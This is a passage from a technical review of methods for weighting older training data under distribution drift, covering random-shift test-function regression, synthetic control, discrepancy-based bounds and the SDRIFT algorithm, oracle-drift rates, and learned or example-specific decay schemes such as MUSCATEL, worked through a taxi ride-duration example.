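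They therefore required that no week get more weight than a newer one, and they capped the latest week's weight at B. They based B on exponential decay with a half-life of 6, 9 or 12 weeks, and chose the half-life and the window by cross-validation. If B is the weight this decay gives the latest of 52 weeks, a nine-week half-life makes B about 7.5%.

Together, the constraints guarantee a minimum effective sample size. No weight can exceed B, so the sum of squared weights can't exceed B either, and the effective number of weeks is at least 1/B, or about 13 in this case. However, the first constraint prevents an older period from getting more weight than a newer one, even when the older one resembles the target more closely. It would have ruled out the taxi weights that favoured 2019 over 2021.

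### What counts as similar

If the random shift model held exactly, any large enough set of test functions with finite variance would lead to the same weights. Real shifts affect some quantities more than others, so which periods count as similar depends on the test functions chosen. Jeong and Rothenhäusler advise choosing quantities for which a close match matters to the prediction. To predict incomes in one US state from data on California and Puerto Rico, they used the shares of workers in about 500 occupations, which are closely related to income. When the target was Washington State, Puerto Rico's weight was close to zero.

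Jeong and colleagues suggest two kinds of test function. The first is the average of each feature, which suits random shifts that affect features and outcomes together. The second is the average outcome within groups of similar examples, which suits changes in the relationship between features and outcomes. For example, if people had kept taking the same trips after the New York toll began, feature averages would have looked alike before and after it, even though rides in the zone had become faster. Average durations within groups of similar rides would have revealed the change.

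For the taxi data, Jeong and colleagues used the average speed for each combination of pick-up location and time of day, with the day split into four periods. They kept only combinations with at least ten rides in every dataset. Average speed depends on the outcome, and they had no outcomes for December 2022, so they matched November 2022 to the Novembers of the three previous years and applied the resulting weights to the Decembers of those years. This works only if years that were alike in November are also alike in December.

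Averages over groups that don't overlap are uncorrelated under the random shift model, but they still need scaling because the averages of small groups vary more. Jeong and colleagues' taxi regression, as they describe it, sums the squared gaps without scaling, which gives small groups too much influence. Multiplying each gap by the square root of the group's share of rides and dividing it by the standard deviation within the group would correct this.

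Jeong and colleagues recommend choosing between the two kinds of test functions by cross-validation, and they regard a principled way of selecting test functions as an open problem. The comparison has to use the trained models' loss on later data rather than the fit of the regression itself, because adding a test function that barely changes over time improves the average fit without improving the weights.

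### The link to synthetic control

Economists use a similar regression to estimate the effects of policies. Abadie and Shang (2026), in *Synthetic Control*, revisit the tobacco programme California adopted in 1988. The method estimates how many cigarettes Californians would have bought without the programme by building a weighted average of other states that resembled California beforehand. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Utah gets 34% and Nevada 24%, while 33 of the 38 states get zero weight.

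The other states correspond to past periods, and the characteristics on which they must resemble California correspond to test functions. *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method* (2018) notes that zero weights are typical of this method. March got a zero weight in the taxi example for the same reason. Doudchenko and Imbens write in *Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods* (2016) that the constraints make it possible to find weights even when there are few quantities to match. They also propose versions with negative weights, which need other safeguards against fitting noise.

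Synthetic control also has a scaling problem, because if no mixture matches California exactly, the result depends on how much weight each characteristic gets. Researchers usually search for the weights that best predict outcomes before the policy. *Predictor Selection for Synthetic Controls* (2022) warns that naive choices can lead to poor predictions after the policy. Under the random shift model, this search is unnecessary because the correct scaling is the one that makes the test functions uncorrelated with unit variance. If the shifts are not random in this sense, researchers have to choose the scaling by validation too.

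Abadie and Shang point out that past outcomes often serve both as characteristics to match and as validation data, which gives them an unfair advantage over other characteristics. So in a study of German reunification, they match countries on data from the 1970s and validate on later data, from the 1980s.

The method most similar to the test-function regression is in *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018), which weights past years as well as states. It chooses year weights so that, in states without the policy, the weighted average of earlier outcomes predicts the later average up to a constant. The rows of this regression are states instead of test functions. If several sets of year weights fit equally well, the method uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, which also has the largest effective sample size. The company could use the same rule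 when it has too many periods for its test functions to determine a single set of weights.

Arkhangelsky and colleagues can fit their year weights to the later period because they observe the other states in it. The taxi company has no data from next month, so it has to assume that the weights that worked for past months will keep working.

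## What can be guaranteed if drift is not random?

The random shift model assumes that the data keep changing in the same way, so the taxi company can learn from past months how much weight to give data of each age. A new toll can break that assumption. Some guarantees hold for any sequence of distributions, even if the changes are not random, but each includes the distance between the past periods and the target period. They therefore bound the error only if the company can measure or bound that distance.

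### Equal weights and weighted mixtures of models

Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, prove such a guarantee for equal weights. Losses have to lie between 0 and 1, and the T training examples have to be independent, though each may come from a different distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class then has an expected loss on the target of at most

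average training loss + average discrepancy to the target + 2·complexity + √(log(1/δ)/(2T)).

Discrepancy is again the largest difference in expected loss over all models in the class. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit pure noise. It is the expected value of the largest average loss that any model in the class can reach when the loss on each example is multiplied by +1 or −1 at random. The last two terms bound the sampling error, and the average discrepancy bounds the drift error.

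Mohri and Muñoz Medina's second guarantee allows unequal weights, but it puts them on models instead of examples. An online algorithm goes through the data in order and updates its model after each example, which produces a sequence of T models. The final predictor is a weighted average of their predictions. To choose the weights w_t, they minimise

Σ_t w_t·a_t + λ·Σ_t w_t²,

where a_t is the loss of model t on the next example plus the discrepancy between that example's distribution and the target. The solution gives model t a weight of (τ − a_t)/(2λ) if a_t is below a threshold τ and zero otherwise, with τ set so that the weights sum to one. For example, with λ = 0.25 and values of a_t of 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.60, the weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. A larger λ spreads the weight over more models.

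This calculation needs the discrepancies to the target, which can't be measured without outcomes from the target period. Mohri and Muñoz Medina suggest a substitute that needs only inputs: the largest change, between a past period and the target period, in how much any two models in the class disagree. This substitute is a valid upper limit on the discrepancy if a single model in the class predicts every outcome exactly in both periods. That condition excludes changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, such as the one the New York toll caused.

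### A bound for weighted training

Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Theory and Algorithm for Batch Distribution Drift Problems*, prove a bound for weighted training itself. They assume that a moderate number of labelled examples from the target period are already available, such as the rides from the first few days of a month. Let k = 0 stand for the target period, β_k for the total weight of period k, and w_i for the weight of a single example. For weights that are fixed in advance and sum to one, Theorem 1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every model f in the class satisfies

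R_{T+1}(f) ≤ Σ_i w_i·loss_i(f) + Σ_k β_k·d_k + 2·C_w + ‖w‖·√(log(1/δ)/2).

The four terms are

- the weighted training loss;
- the weighted sum of the discrepancies d_k between each past period and the target;
- the complexity of the class, where C_w is the Rademacher complexity with each example's loss multiplied by its weight;
- a term proportional to the norm of the weights, ‖w‖ = √(Σ_i w_i²), which is one over the square root of the effective sample size.

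The discrepancy counts only increases in loss from the past period to the target, because a decrease cannot invalidate an upper limit.

The proof has three steps. First, replacing example i changes the weighted training loss by at most its weight w_i, and a standard inequality uses this fact to give the last term of the bound. The inequality requires the examples to be independent but not identically distributed. Second, the complexity term accounts for the gap between the training loss and the expected loss on the weighted past, for all models at once. Third, moving from the weighted past to the target adds at most the discrepancy.

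We can use the bound to compare weights for two past months with 2,000 rides each, discrepancies of 0.02 for the later month and 0.05 for the earlier one, and no target data yet. We assume that C_w equals ‖w‖, which is typical for linear models with limited coefficients, and that the training loss is about the same for all weights. With δ = 0.05, the other three terms add up to 0.092 for recent-only training and 0.086 for equal weights. The best weights are 0.65 on the later month and 0.35 on the earlier one, which give 0.084. With more than about 11,500 rides a month, the best weight on the earlier month is zero, because including it would add more discrepancy than it would remove in sampling error.

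A sharper version of the theorem replaces the sum of discrepancies with a single discrepancy between the target and the weighted mixture of past periods. The mixture can be closer to the target than any single period is. If rides were longer than the target's in one month and shorter in another, the two differences partly cancel in the mixture. The sum doesn't account for this, but it is easier to work with because each period has its own fixed discrepancy.

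Awasthi and colleagues also show that the discrepancy term is tight. For any weights, some model in the class has a target loss that exceeds its weighted training loss by nearly the full discrepancy, apart from the complexity and norm terms. But training may never select that model, so the bound can be far too high for the model the company uses.

Theorem 1 does not apply if the company chooses the weights after looking at the data. If the list of candidate weightings is short, the company can fix this by dividing δ by the number of candidates and applying the theorem to each one. The guarantee then covers all of them at once. With 131 candidates and δ = 0.05, the last term grows by about 60%.

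Theorem 2 covers a continuous range of weights, but it is much weaker. Its bound includes terms that grow with the distance between the chosen weights and a set of reference weights, measured as the sum of the absolute differences. Awasthi and colleagues suggest using reference weights that are equal on the target examples and zero elsewhere. If the chosen weights sum to one, giving a share s of the weight to past data makes the distance at least 2s. The theorem requires a distance below 1, so past data must get less than half of the weight. One of the added terms is five times the distance, or at least 10s. With 10% of the weight on past data, this term alone reaches 1, the largest possible loss, so the bound is no longer informative. The company will usually want to give past data more than 10% because it has few target examples. Theorem 2 is therefore more useful for designing an algorithm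 than for providing a numerical guarantee.

### DRIFT and SDRIFT

Awasthi and colleagues turn the bound into an algorithm called DRIFT, which chooses the model and the weights together. They use a simplified version, SDRIFT, in all their tests. It minimises

Σ_i w_i·(loss_i(f) + d_k(i)) + λ_1·‖w − w_ref‖_1 + λ_2·‖w‖² + λ_∞·max_i(w_i)·‖f‖²,

where k(i) is the period of example i, w_ref are the reference weights, and ‖f‖² is the sum of squared coefficients for a linear model. The first term adds the discrepancy of an example's period to the example's loss, so a ride from a dissimilar month has to fit the model better to earn the same weight. The λ_1 term keeps the weights close to the target examples, the λ_2 term keeps the effective sample size from getting too small, and the λ_∞ term limits complexity. DRIFT has one more term, the discrepancy between the weighted examples and the reference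 examples. This can never exceed ‖w − w_ref‖_1, which is why SDRIFT can absorb it into the λ_1 term.

The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the weights fixed and train the model. This is ordinary weighted training with a penalty on large coefficients.
2. Hold the model fixed and adjust the weights. Examples with a low loss from periods with a low discrepancy gain weight, within the limits set by the penalties.

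If the loss is convex, each step is a convex problem, and neither step can raise the objective. In Awasthi and colleagues' tests, 50 rounds were always enough. But the joint problem is not convex, so the result may depend on the starting point and may not be the best overall.

SDRIFT gives every example its own weight. In one simulation, Awasthi and colleagues flipped the sign of some outcomes in a past period, and SDRIFT gave those examples almost no weight. It could also discount correct records that the model fits badly, such as rides delayed by an accident. If such rides are just as common in the target period, dropping them from the old data makes the predictions too optimistic.

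### Estimating the discrepancies

To estimate the discrepancy of a past period, the company searches for the model with the largest gap between its average loss on the target examples and its average loss on that period. For convex losses, this gap is a difference of two convex functions, which Awasthi and colleagues maximize in rounds. In each round, they replace the target loss with a linear approximation at the current model and solve the convex problem that remains. They never needed more than 20 rounds. For squared error, a method of this kind reaches the true maximum.

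The estimate has an error of order √(1/n_k + 1/n_0), where n_0 is the number of labelled target examples. With a million rides in a past month and 200 from the target month, the error is about 0.07, nearly all of it due to the small target sample. For a comparison between two neighbouring past months, the error is about 0.001. Awasthi and colleagues use these accurate comparisons between past months to correct the inaccurate comparisons with the target month. By the triangle inequality, two neighbouring months' discrepancies from the target cannot differ by more than the discrepancy between the two months. They therefore find the values closest to the raw estimates, in squared distance, that satisfy these limits.

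Suppose the raw estimates for three successive months are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.09, and neighbouring months can differ by at most 0.02. The corrected values are 0.077, 0.057 and 0.077. The correction removes implausible jumps, but it can't remove an error shared by all the estimates, which can arise because they all depend on the same 200 target rides.

Awasthi and colleagues show that the company gains nothing by avoiding the search and using the gap for its current model instead of the largest gap over all models. That gap is the target loss minus the weighted training loss, so adding it to the weighted training loss gives the target loss, and the company would be training on the 200 target rides alone. They suggest instead that the company train a model on part of the target sample and search only among models close to it, which usually gives a smaller discrepancy.

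In this approach, the company uses labelled target data to measure relationship changes, set the reference weights, and choose λ_1, λ_2 and λ_∞ by validation. Validation can take the most data. To predict flight delays, Awasthi and colleagues used 200 target flights for training and another 300 for validation.

Their variant for few or no target labels relies on unlabelled discrepancy plus a second term for how well a single model fits the outcomes in both periods. Without target labels, the company has to assume that the second term is small. Using the latest past month as a stand-in for the target avoids this problem only if next month resembles that month.

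### Separating learning error from drift error

Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, avoid discrepancy altogether. They compare three predictors: the trained model, the best possible predictor for the weighted mixture of past distributions, and the best possible predictor for the target. The best possible predictors need not belong to the model class. Up to a constant factor, the loss of the trained model in excess of the best possible loss is at most

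learning error + drift error,

where the learning error is the average squared distance between the first two predictors, and the drift error is the average squared distance between the last two. Both averages run over cases from the target period.

On the route where the toll cut the average ride from 20 minutes to 18, the best prediction for the weighted past is 18.5 minutes if the old rides keep 25% of the weight. That is 0.5 minutes above the current average, so the drift error is 0.5², or 0.25 squared minutes. It would be the same with a million rides, because it depends only on the weights and the distributions. The learning error depends on the sample and the model class. For this average, it is 64 divided by the effective sample size, because individual ride times have a variance of 64.

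For a linear model with p coefficients, Brock and Nagler show that the learning error is at most of order p·log(n)/n_eff, where n_eff is the effective sample size. They call this a fast rate because it shrinks in proportion to 1/n_eff, whereas the sampling terms in the discrepancy bounds shrink like 1/√n_eff. With an effective sample size of 10,000, 1/n_eff is 0.0001 and 1/√n_eff is 0.01. The error shrinks more slowly for more flexible models, such as step functions on one input, for which the rate is n_eff^(−2/3).

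The fast rate requires several conditions:

- The expected loss must rise roughly with the square of the distance from the best predictor. Squared error meets this condition exactly, and a rescaled logistic loss also meets it under standard conditions.
- Losses and predictions must be bounded, although Brock and Nagler note that milder conditions would do.
- If two models make similar predictions on average in one period, they must do so in every period. This fails if a type of ride is common in the target month but almost absent from the past, because the past data then can't tell the company which model is right for those rides.

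The examples need not be independent, which matters for taxi data because rides on the same evening share weather and traffic jams. The theory does require dependence to fade with distance in time. Brock and Nagler measure this dependence in two ways. The first is ρ(k), the largest possible correlation between a quantity at one time and a quantity k steps later. The main noise term grows by a factor of 1 + 2·(ρ(1) + ρ(2) + …). If the correlation is 0.5 at one step and halves with each further step, this factor is 3, so the data are about as informative as a third as many independent examples.

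The second measure is how close the past and the distant future are to full independence. The proof cuts the sequence into blocks and replaces them with independent blocks, which works only if the blocks are long enough for dependence to fade. If dependence fades slowly, the blocks must be longer and therefore fewer, which can slow the convergence rate. In one such case, earlier results gave a rate of n^(−3/4), or 0.001 for 10,000 examples. Brock and Nagler recover 1/n, or 0.0001, apart from constants and logarithms. They also require that two models whose predictions are close on average not be far apart for any input. Linear models meet this condition if their inputs vary enough in every direction.

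The guarantee also holds for all weights in a chosen family at once, so the company can tune a half-life on the same data and still rely on the guarantee. How much this weakens the guarantee depends on how flexible the family is. Windows and exponential decay weaken it only a little, as would a free weight for each of a few long periods. The explicit rates don't cover SDRIFT, which uses a free weight for every example.

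For a single break, the split shows how far a window should reach into the old data. Suppose d examples have arrived since the break, the best predictor moved by Δ, and the learning error for a window of s examples is c/s. Old data make up a share of 1 − d/s of the window, so the excess risk is about

c/s + Δ²·(1 − d/s)².

For any large d, the best window includes about c/(2Δ²) old examples. On the toll route, c is 64 and Δ is 2, which gives 8 old rides, matching the exact calculation with 2,000 new rides. The number is larger when the break is smaller or the data are noisier. When the mix of inputs changes, Brock and Nagler's bound also multiplies Δ² by a factor for the size of that change.

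### Why drift enters quadratically

A second paper, *Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026), compares models within the class. An oracle is the model that someone with unlimited data would choose from the class. Oracle drift is the excess risk, in the target period, of the oracle for the weighted past. The full error consists of estimation error, oracle drift and the error that the best model in the class makes.

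Oracle drift is at most twice the discrepancy between the weighted past and the target, but it can be far smaller. The target loss is almost flat near its minimum, so shifting the best coefficients by a small amount x adds excess risk proportional to x², as with Huang and Wang's well-behaved losses. Discrepancy is measured over all models in the class, including ones far from the minimum, where the loss is steep and the same shift changes it by an amount proportional to x.

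For the toll route, suppose the class contains all constant predictions from 15 to 25 minutes, and let π be the share of weight on the old rides. The best prediction for the weighted past is off by 2π minutes, so the oracle drift is 4π². The discrepancy is 24π, reached at the prediction of 25 minutes, so the discrepancy limit is twice that, or 48π. With a quarter of the weight on old rides, the oracle drift is 0.25 and the discrepancy limit is 12. With 1%, they are 0.0004 and 0.48.

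Discrepancy can also be large when the best model has not changed, as with the road works that raise every model's squared error by the same amount. Restricting the search to models near the best one doesn't help, because their losses rise just as much. Subtracting each period's lowest possible loss, as Huang and Wang's similarity measure does, solves this problem.

That correction is not enough if the inputs change. Suppose duration is a fixed linear function of distance and long rides become more common. A model with the wrong slope now has a higher loss, even relative to the best model, so the discrepancy is positive. But the right slope is still the best one, so the oracle drift is zero. This depends on the linear model being correct, since the best fit for a model that is too simple changes with the mix of rides.

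Brock and Nagler prove that, for linear regression, the quadratic form is exact up to constants, provided that the best coefficients don't lie at the edge of the allowed range and the inputs vary enough in every direction. If two inputs nearly always move together, the data barely determine their separate coefficients, and a small change in the distribution can change the best model a lot. For other models, the quadratic bound holds if the target loss curves upward between the two best models, but it weakens as the curvature approaches zero.

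### What this changes when drift is slow

The difference between the two bounds matters most when drift is slow. Let each observation be its own period, and suppose that the mismatch between an observation and the target grows by at most κ with every step of age. *Beyond Discrepancy* treats exponential decay with a horizon of s = 1/(1 − θ) observations. Without constants and logarithms, the bounds on the excess risk are

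p/s + κ²·s² with oracle drift, and p/s + κ·s with discrepancy.

For p = 10 and κ = 0.0001, the first sum is smallest at s = 794 and the second at s = 316, which correspond to half-lives of about 550 and 219 observations. The next table gives the best horizon under each bound for p = 10. The last column shows how much the first sum increases if the company uses the shorter horizon.

| κ | Horizon from oracle drift | Horizon from discrepancy | Increase from using the shorter horizon |
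|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37 | 32 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 171 | 100 | 25% |
| 0.0001 | 794 | 316 | 73% |
| 0.00001 | 3,684 | 1,000 | 148% |

The choice of bound hardly matters when drift is fast, but when drift is slow, the discrepancy bound leads the company to discard most of the useful history. The missing constants affect the exact numbers but not how the gap widens as drift slows, because one horizon grows like κ^(−2/3) and the other like κ^(−1/2).

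The short horizon comes from combining a fast rate for noise with a linear term for drift. The older worst-case bound for windows also has a linear drift term, but its noise term is √(p/s). Minimising √(p/s) + κ·s gives s = 630, which is close to 794. The older bound therefore leads to reasonable windows, even though the error it guarantees is much too high.

Model complexity also affects the horizon. If the company splits an input into q equal ranges and predicts one average for each, the estimation error is of order q/s, and the error from using steps instead of a smooth curve is of order 1/q². For a fixed horizon, the best q grows like the cube root of s, so 1,000 observations support about 10 ranges and 8,000 support about 20. Finer ranges can also reveal more drift, which favours a shorter horizon or a coarser model. Brock and Nagler therefore recommend choosing the horizon and the level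 of detail together.

### A worst-case limit compared with an exact average

Jeong and colleagues' formula for the random shift model gives the expected excess risk over all the random shifts that could have occurred, so the excess risk in a particular month may be several times higher. A worst-case bound for arbitrary drift covers the shift that does occur, with probability 1 − δ over the sample, but it depends on a discrepancy or drift rate that the company has to supply.

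The random shift model and the worst-case bound also differ on the value of averaging. Suppose average ride durations shift independently from month to month, with a standard deviation of 0.4 minutes, and sampling error is negligible. Under the random shift model, using one past month to predict the next gives an expected squared error of 0.32. Averaging twelve past months reduces it to 0.17, because their shifts partly cancel. Suppose instead that the company knows only that each past month differs from the target by at most 0.57 minutes. All twelve could differ in the same direction, so the bound on the squared error is 0.32 however many months the company averages. A worst-case bound gives no reason to spread weight over equally distant periods except to reduce sampling error. With a million rides a month, sampling error is small, so minimizing the bound leads to recent-only training whenever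 the latest month has a clearly smaller discrepancy than the rest, even if the shifts are random and a mixture would do better.

In return, the worst-case bounds remain valid after a toll, a strike or any other change that affects many rides in the same way. The random model's average assumes that many small groups of rides shift independently, so it is not valid after such a change. If past changes are typical of future ones, though, the average is the more useful guide to weights, because the company can estimate everything the model requires from its own history.

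Once labelled target data exist, testing a finished model on held-out examples is a better way to certify it than either kind of result. The company can set aside 500 rides from the target month and measure the model's error rate on them. If these rides are independent draws from that month, then with 95% probability the true error rate is at most 5.5 percentage points above the measured one. This holds for any drift and any weights, and the company does not have to estimate a discrepancy.

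## Can decay rates be learned, and should they differ between examples?

To choose period weights from a list of candidates, the company has to train a model for each one. This is manageable for a single decay rate, but with 25 values for each of three parameters there would be 15,625 models to train. A gradient method avoids the list by calculating how each parameter should change to lower the loss on later data. Bennett and Clarkson (2022), in *Time Series Prediction under Distribution Shift using Differentiable Forgetting*, apply this idea to any weighting that is a smooth function of age, which they call a forgetting mechanism. They test two:

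w(j) = exp(−η₁·j),

w(j) = exp(−η₁·j − η₂·j² − η₃·log(j + 1)),

where j is the age of an example. The first is exponential decay. The second adds a term that speeds up the decay with age and a term that makes it fast at first and slow later.

### Tuning the decay through the trained model

The method solves one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is ordinary weighted training, which finds the best model for given decay parameters. The outer problem is to find the decay parameters whose model has the lowest loss on later data.

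1. Set aside the latest stretch of data for validation.
2. Pick starting values for the decay parameters and train the model on the older data with the resulting weights.
3. Calculate how the validation loss would change if each decay parameter changed slightly and the company retrained the model.
4. Move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the validation loss, retrain, and return to step 3 until the loss stops falling.
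5. Repeat from other starting values, because the validation loss can have several local minima, and keep the best result.
6. Train the final model on all the data, including the validation data.

Suppose rides on one route averaged 18 minutes in the latest training month and 20 minutes in the month before, with equal numbers of rides. If the latest month has weight 1 and the earlier month has weight θ, the prediction is (18 + 20θ)/(1 + θ), which is 18.67 minutes for θ = 0.5. Rides in the validation month averaged 18.4 minutes, so the prediction is 0.27 minutes too high. Raising θ raises the prediction at a rate of 2/(1 + θ)² = 0.89, so the squared error grows at a rate of 2 × 0.27 × 0.89 = 0.47. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore lowers θ from 0.50 to 0.45. Further steps move θ toward 0.25, where the prediction matches the validation average of 18.4 minutes.

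For a model with many coefficients b, there is usually no formula for the prediction in terms of θ. But the implicit function theorem still gives the effect of a decay parameter η on the trained coefficients:

∂b/∂η = −H⁻¹ · ∂(∇L)/∂η,

where ∇L is the gradient of the weighted training loss with respect to the coefficients and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Training ends where ∇L is zero. A change in η makes ∇L non-zero, and the formula gives the change in b that brings it back to zero. Multiplying this by the gradient of the validation loss gives the answer to step 3.

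The gradient method uses the same H for all decay parameters, so adding a parameter takes little extra work, whereas in a grid search it multiplies the size of the grid. With only one parameter, the gradient method may save no work. Bennett and Clarkson's grid has 25 values, while their gradient search makes 50 passes from each of five starting points, though they found that one starting point usually gives similar results.

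Step 6 gives every validation example the same weight as the newest training example. With a half-life of 50 examples, 100 validation examples get 58% of the total weight. They would get 75% if the decay continued up to the present. The final model therefore adapts more slowly than the tuned half-life suggests.

Bennett and Clarkson simulated time series of 3,000 steps and predicted each value from the three before it. In one setting, the coefficient that links each value to the previous one jumps from 0.9 to −0.9 and later back. In another, it falls steadily from 1 to −1. They also modelled the daily returns of 50 American shares using three market-wide factors. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000 for the simulated series and by 10,000 for the shares.

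| Weights | Sudden changes | Steady drift | No drift | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.00 | 17.2 | 2.54 | 2.60 |
| Exponential, grid search | 2.63 | 3.00 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| Exponential, gradient | 3.96 | 17.2 | 2.55 | 2.59 |
| Three parameters, gradient | 2.60 | 2.80 | 2.57 | 2.49 |

The noise alone contributes 2.5 to the error on the simulated series, so the three-parameter weights did nearly as well as possible. The gradient search for a single rate, however, did hardly better than equal weights on both drifting series. A grid search over the same formula found good rates, so exponential decay was not the problem. Bennett and Clarkson describe the two searches as comparable on most datasets and do not explain the exceptions. A company with only one rate to set is probably better off using a grid search.

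The search is harder for neural networks because their training loss has many minima, and inverting H near a sharp minimum is unstable. Bennett and Clarkson report from later work that training methods that favour flat minima help. They also found that replacing H with the identity matrix gave competitive results with much less computation.

### A different mixture of decay rates for each example

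These forgetting mechanisms weight all examples of the same age equally. This is right under the random shift model, because the noise ratio and the duration of shifts are the same for every group of rides. But some kinds of data may go out of date faster than others. *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning* (Jain and Shenoy, 2024) gives the example of social media, where some topics are always present and others soon disappear. Its method, MUSCATEL (multi-scale temporal learning), makes the decay depend on the content of each example.

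They build it up from a single exponential decay, e^(−a·j). The next version is a mixture,

w(j) = z₁·e^(−a₁·j) + z₂·e^(−a₂·j) + … + z_K·e^(−a_K·j),

where the rates a_k are fixed in advance and only the mixing weights z_k have to be learned. Jain and Shenoy use 16 rates, each twice the one before. If the shortest half-life is one day, the longest is then about 90 years. A mixture can fall quickly at first and slowly later, which a single exponential cannot.

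In the full method, a small neural network called the scorer sets the mixing weights from the inputs x of each example:

w(x, j) = g₁(x)·e^(−a₁·j) + … + g_K(x)·e^(−a_K·j).

For example, suppose road works and new traffic rules keep changing daytime rides in the city centre, while night rides to the airport hardly change from year to year. Suppose also that we use only two decays, with half-lives of 2 and 24 months. The scorer gives them mixing weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for central rides, and 0.1 and 0.9 for airport rides.

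| Age in months | 2-month decay | 24-month decay | Central ride | Airport ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A single half-life would be a compromise between central and airport rides. If it were six months, every year-old ride would have a weight of 0.25. That is about three times the table's weight for a central ride, and less than half the table's weight for an airport ride.

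Different decay rates also change the mix of inputs. Over a long history with steady traffic, the weights in the table give airport rides 4.9 times the total weight of the same number of central rides. If airport rides are 4% of traffic, they get 17% of the weight in the training loss. This matters little for a flexible model but can distort a crude one. The mixing weights don't have to sum to one, so the scorer can correct the imbalance by lowering all the mixing weights for airport rides.

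The rates themselves need little tuning. Jain and Shenoy describe eight rates in their appendix, each four times the one before, and report that using 16 made no noticeable difference. *Your Temporal Link Predictor Is Blind to Who Is Active* (2026) uses a similar mixture inside a model that predicts interactions in a network, and derives the rates from the timestamps. The timescales run from the smallest gap between two timestamps to the length of the history, with about two intervals for every factor of ten and at most 16 rates. By this rule, five years of monthly data need five rates.

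Restricting the scorer to a mixture of exponentials seems to help. In *Learning the importance of training data under concept drift* (2024), Jain and Shenoy also tried a network that computed the weight freely from a photo and its age. It did worse than a version with one fixed decay rate, in which only the overall level of the weight depended on the photo. They think the mixture works well because it is both simple and expressive.

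A scorer can also detect old data without being given its age. One that received only the photos still gave older ones somewhat lower weights on average. On another set of photos, the full method gave the highest weights to modern-looking cameras and computers.

### How MUSCATEL trains the scorer

The training data end at time T, and the scorer's parameters φ are tuned on a short stretch immediately afterwards, from T+1 to T+Δ:

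choose φ to minimise the average loss of f_φ on the data from T+1 to T+Δ,

where f_φ is the model that minimises Σ_i w_φ(x_i, j_i)·loss_i(f).

In their largest test, Jain and Shenoy train a model on 18 million photos, spanning about 54 months, to recognise where in the world a photo was taken. They tune the scorer on two million photos from the next six months.

The formula for ∂b/∂η also applies here, with φ in place of η, but H is far too large to invert for a big network. Jain and Shenoy approximate its inverse by a series:

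H⁻¹ ≈ s·[I + (I − s·H) + (I − s·H)² + …],

where s is the step size used in training the model and I is the identity matrix. With a single coefficient, H = 4 and s = 0.1, the series is 0.1·(1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 0.25, which is 1/H. The first five terms already give 0.23. Instead of training the model to the end before each change to the scorer, they update the scorer once after every five updates of the model.

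A simpler variant alternates between the two and looks only one training step ahead. It changes the mixing weight g_k(x_i) in proportion to

e^(−a_k·j_i) · (∇loss_i · ∇V),

where ∇V is the gradient of the validation loss. The product in brackets is positive if a training step on example i would also lower the validation loss. Suppose the model predicts 19 minutes for a route and the validation rides average 18. With squared error, the validation gradient is 2. An old ride of 20 minutes has a gradient of −2, so the product is −4 and the weight falls. An old ride of 17 minutes has a gradient of 4, so the product is 8 and the weight rises.

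Single rides are very noisy, though. If old rides average 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 8, the product averages −4 with a standard deviation of 32, and about 256 rides are needed to make the average twice as large as its standard error. A free weight for every ride would mostly fit this noise, whereas the scorer has to give similar rides similar weights. The scorer uses only the inputs, so unlike SDRIFT, it can't discount a ride just because an accident delayed it.

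Jain and Shenoy report that their method needs about as many passes through the data as ordinary training, but each pass takes 1.2 to 1.5 times as long. The implicit gradient and the alternating updates gave similar results, with a modest trade-off between accuracy and running time. On the photos, accuracy rose at each step from equal weights to a single decay, then to a shared mixture, and finally to a separate mixture for each photo.

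### Time-varying propensity scores

Weights can also depend on both content and time without a validation loss. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Varying Propensity Score to Bridge the Gap between the Past and Present*, weight an example from period t by how much more or less common such examples are in the latest period T:

ω(x, T, t) = p_T(x)/p_t(x).

Here x includes both the inputs and the outcome, so the weights can respond to changes in the relationship between them. If the ratios are exact, the weighted data from each past period have the same distribution as the data from the latest period.

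Nobody knows these probabilities, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. For each ride, the company takes the true month and a randomly chosen wrong one, and trains a function g(x, t) to tell which is which. If a type of ride makes up 2% of the rides in March and 1% in January, and the months are equally large, the correct odds for such a ride are 2 to 1 in favour of March. These odds are the ratio the company needs, and it can calculate them as

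ω(x, T, t) = exp(g(x, T) − g(x, t)).

A standard propensity score requires dividing the data into "old" and "current". The time-varying score doesn't need this division, and it lets an old example regain weight if earlier conditions return. In a test without shift, Fakoor and colleagues found that their weights did about as well as pooling.

Ratios can become very large for examples that used to be rare, so Fakoor and colleagues cap the weights at 1. The cap reduces noise but corrects only part of a shift. For the shift in New York taxi pick-ups during the pandemic, the exact ratios are 0.68 for dense commercial zones (whose share of pick-ups fell from 25.7% to 17.6%), 1.27 for denser residential zones (whose share rose from 15.1% to 19.2%) and 1.07 for all other zones. With the cap, the last two ratios become 1, so the weighted old data have 19.2% commercial pick-ups instead of 17.6%, and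 16.4% residential pick-ups instead of 19.2%.

The method also assumes that the next period will resemble the latest one. If monthly shifts don't last, exact ratios would weight all the older data to match the latest month's temporary shift, and the drift error would be as large as in recent-only training.

### The price of flexibility

Exponential decay has one parameter, and a mixture of 16 decays has 16. Jain and Shenoy's scorer has four layers of 32 channels, or nearly 29,000 parameters before the final layer if its filters are three by three. Two million validation photos may be enough to keep sampling error low, but they all come from the same six months, which may have been unusual.

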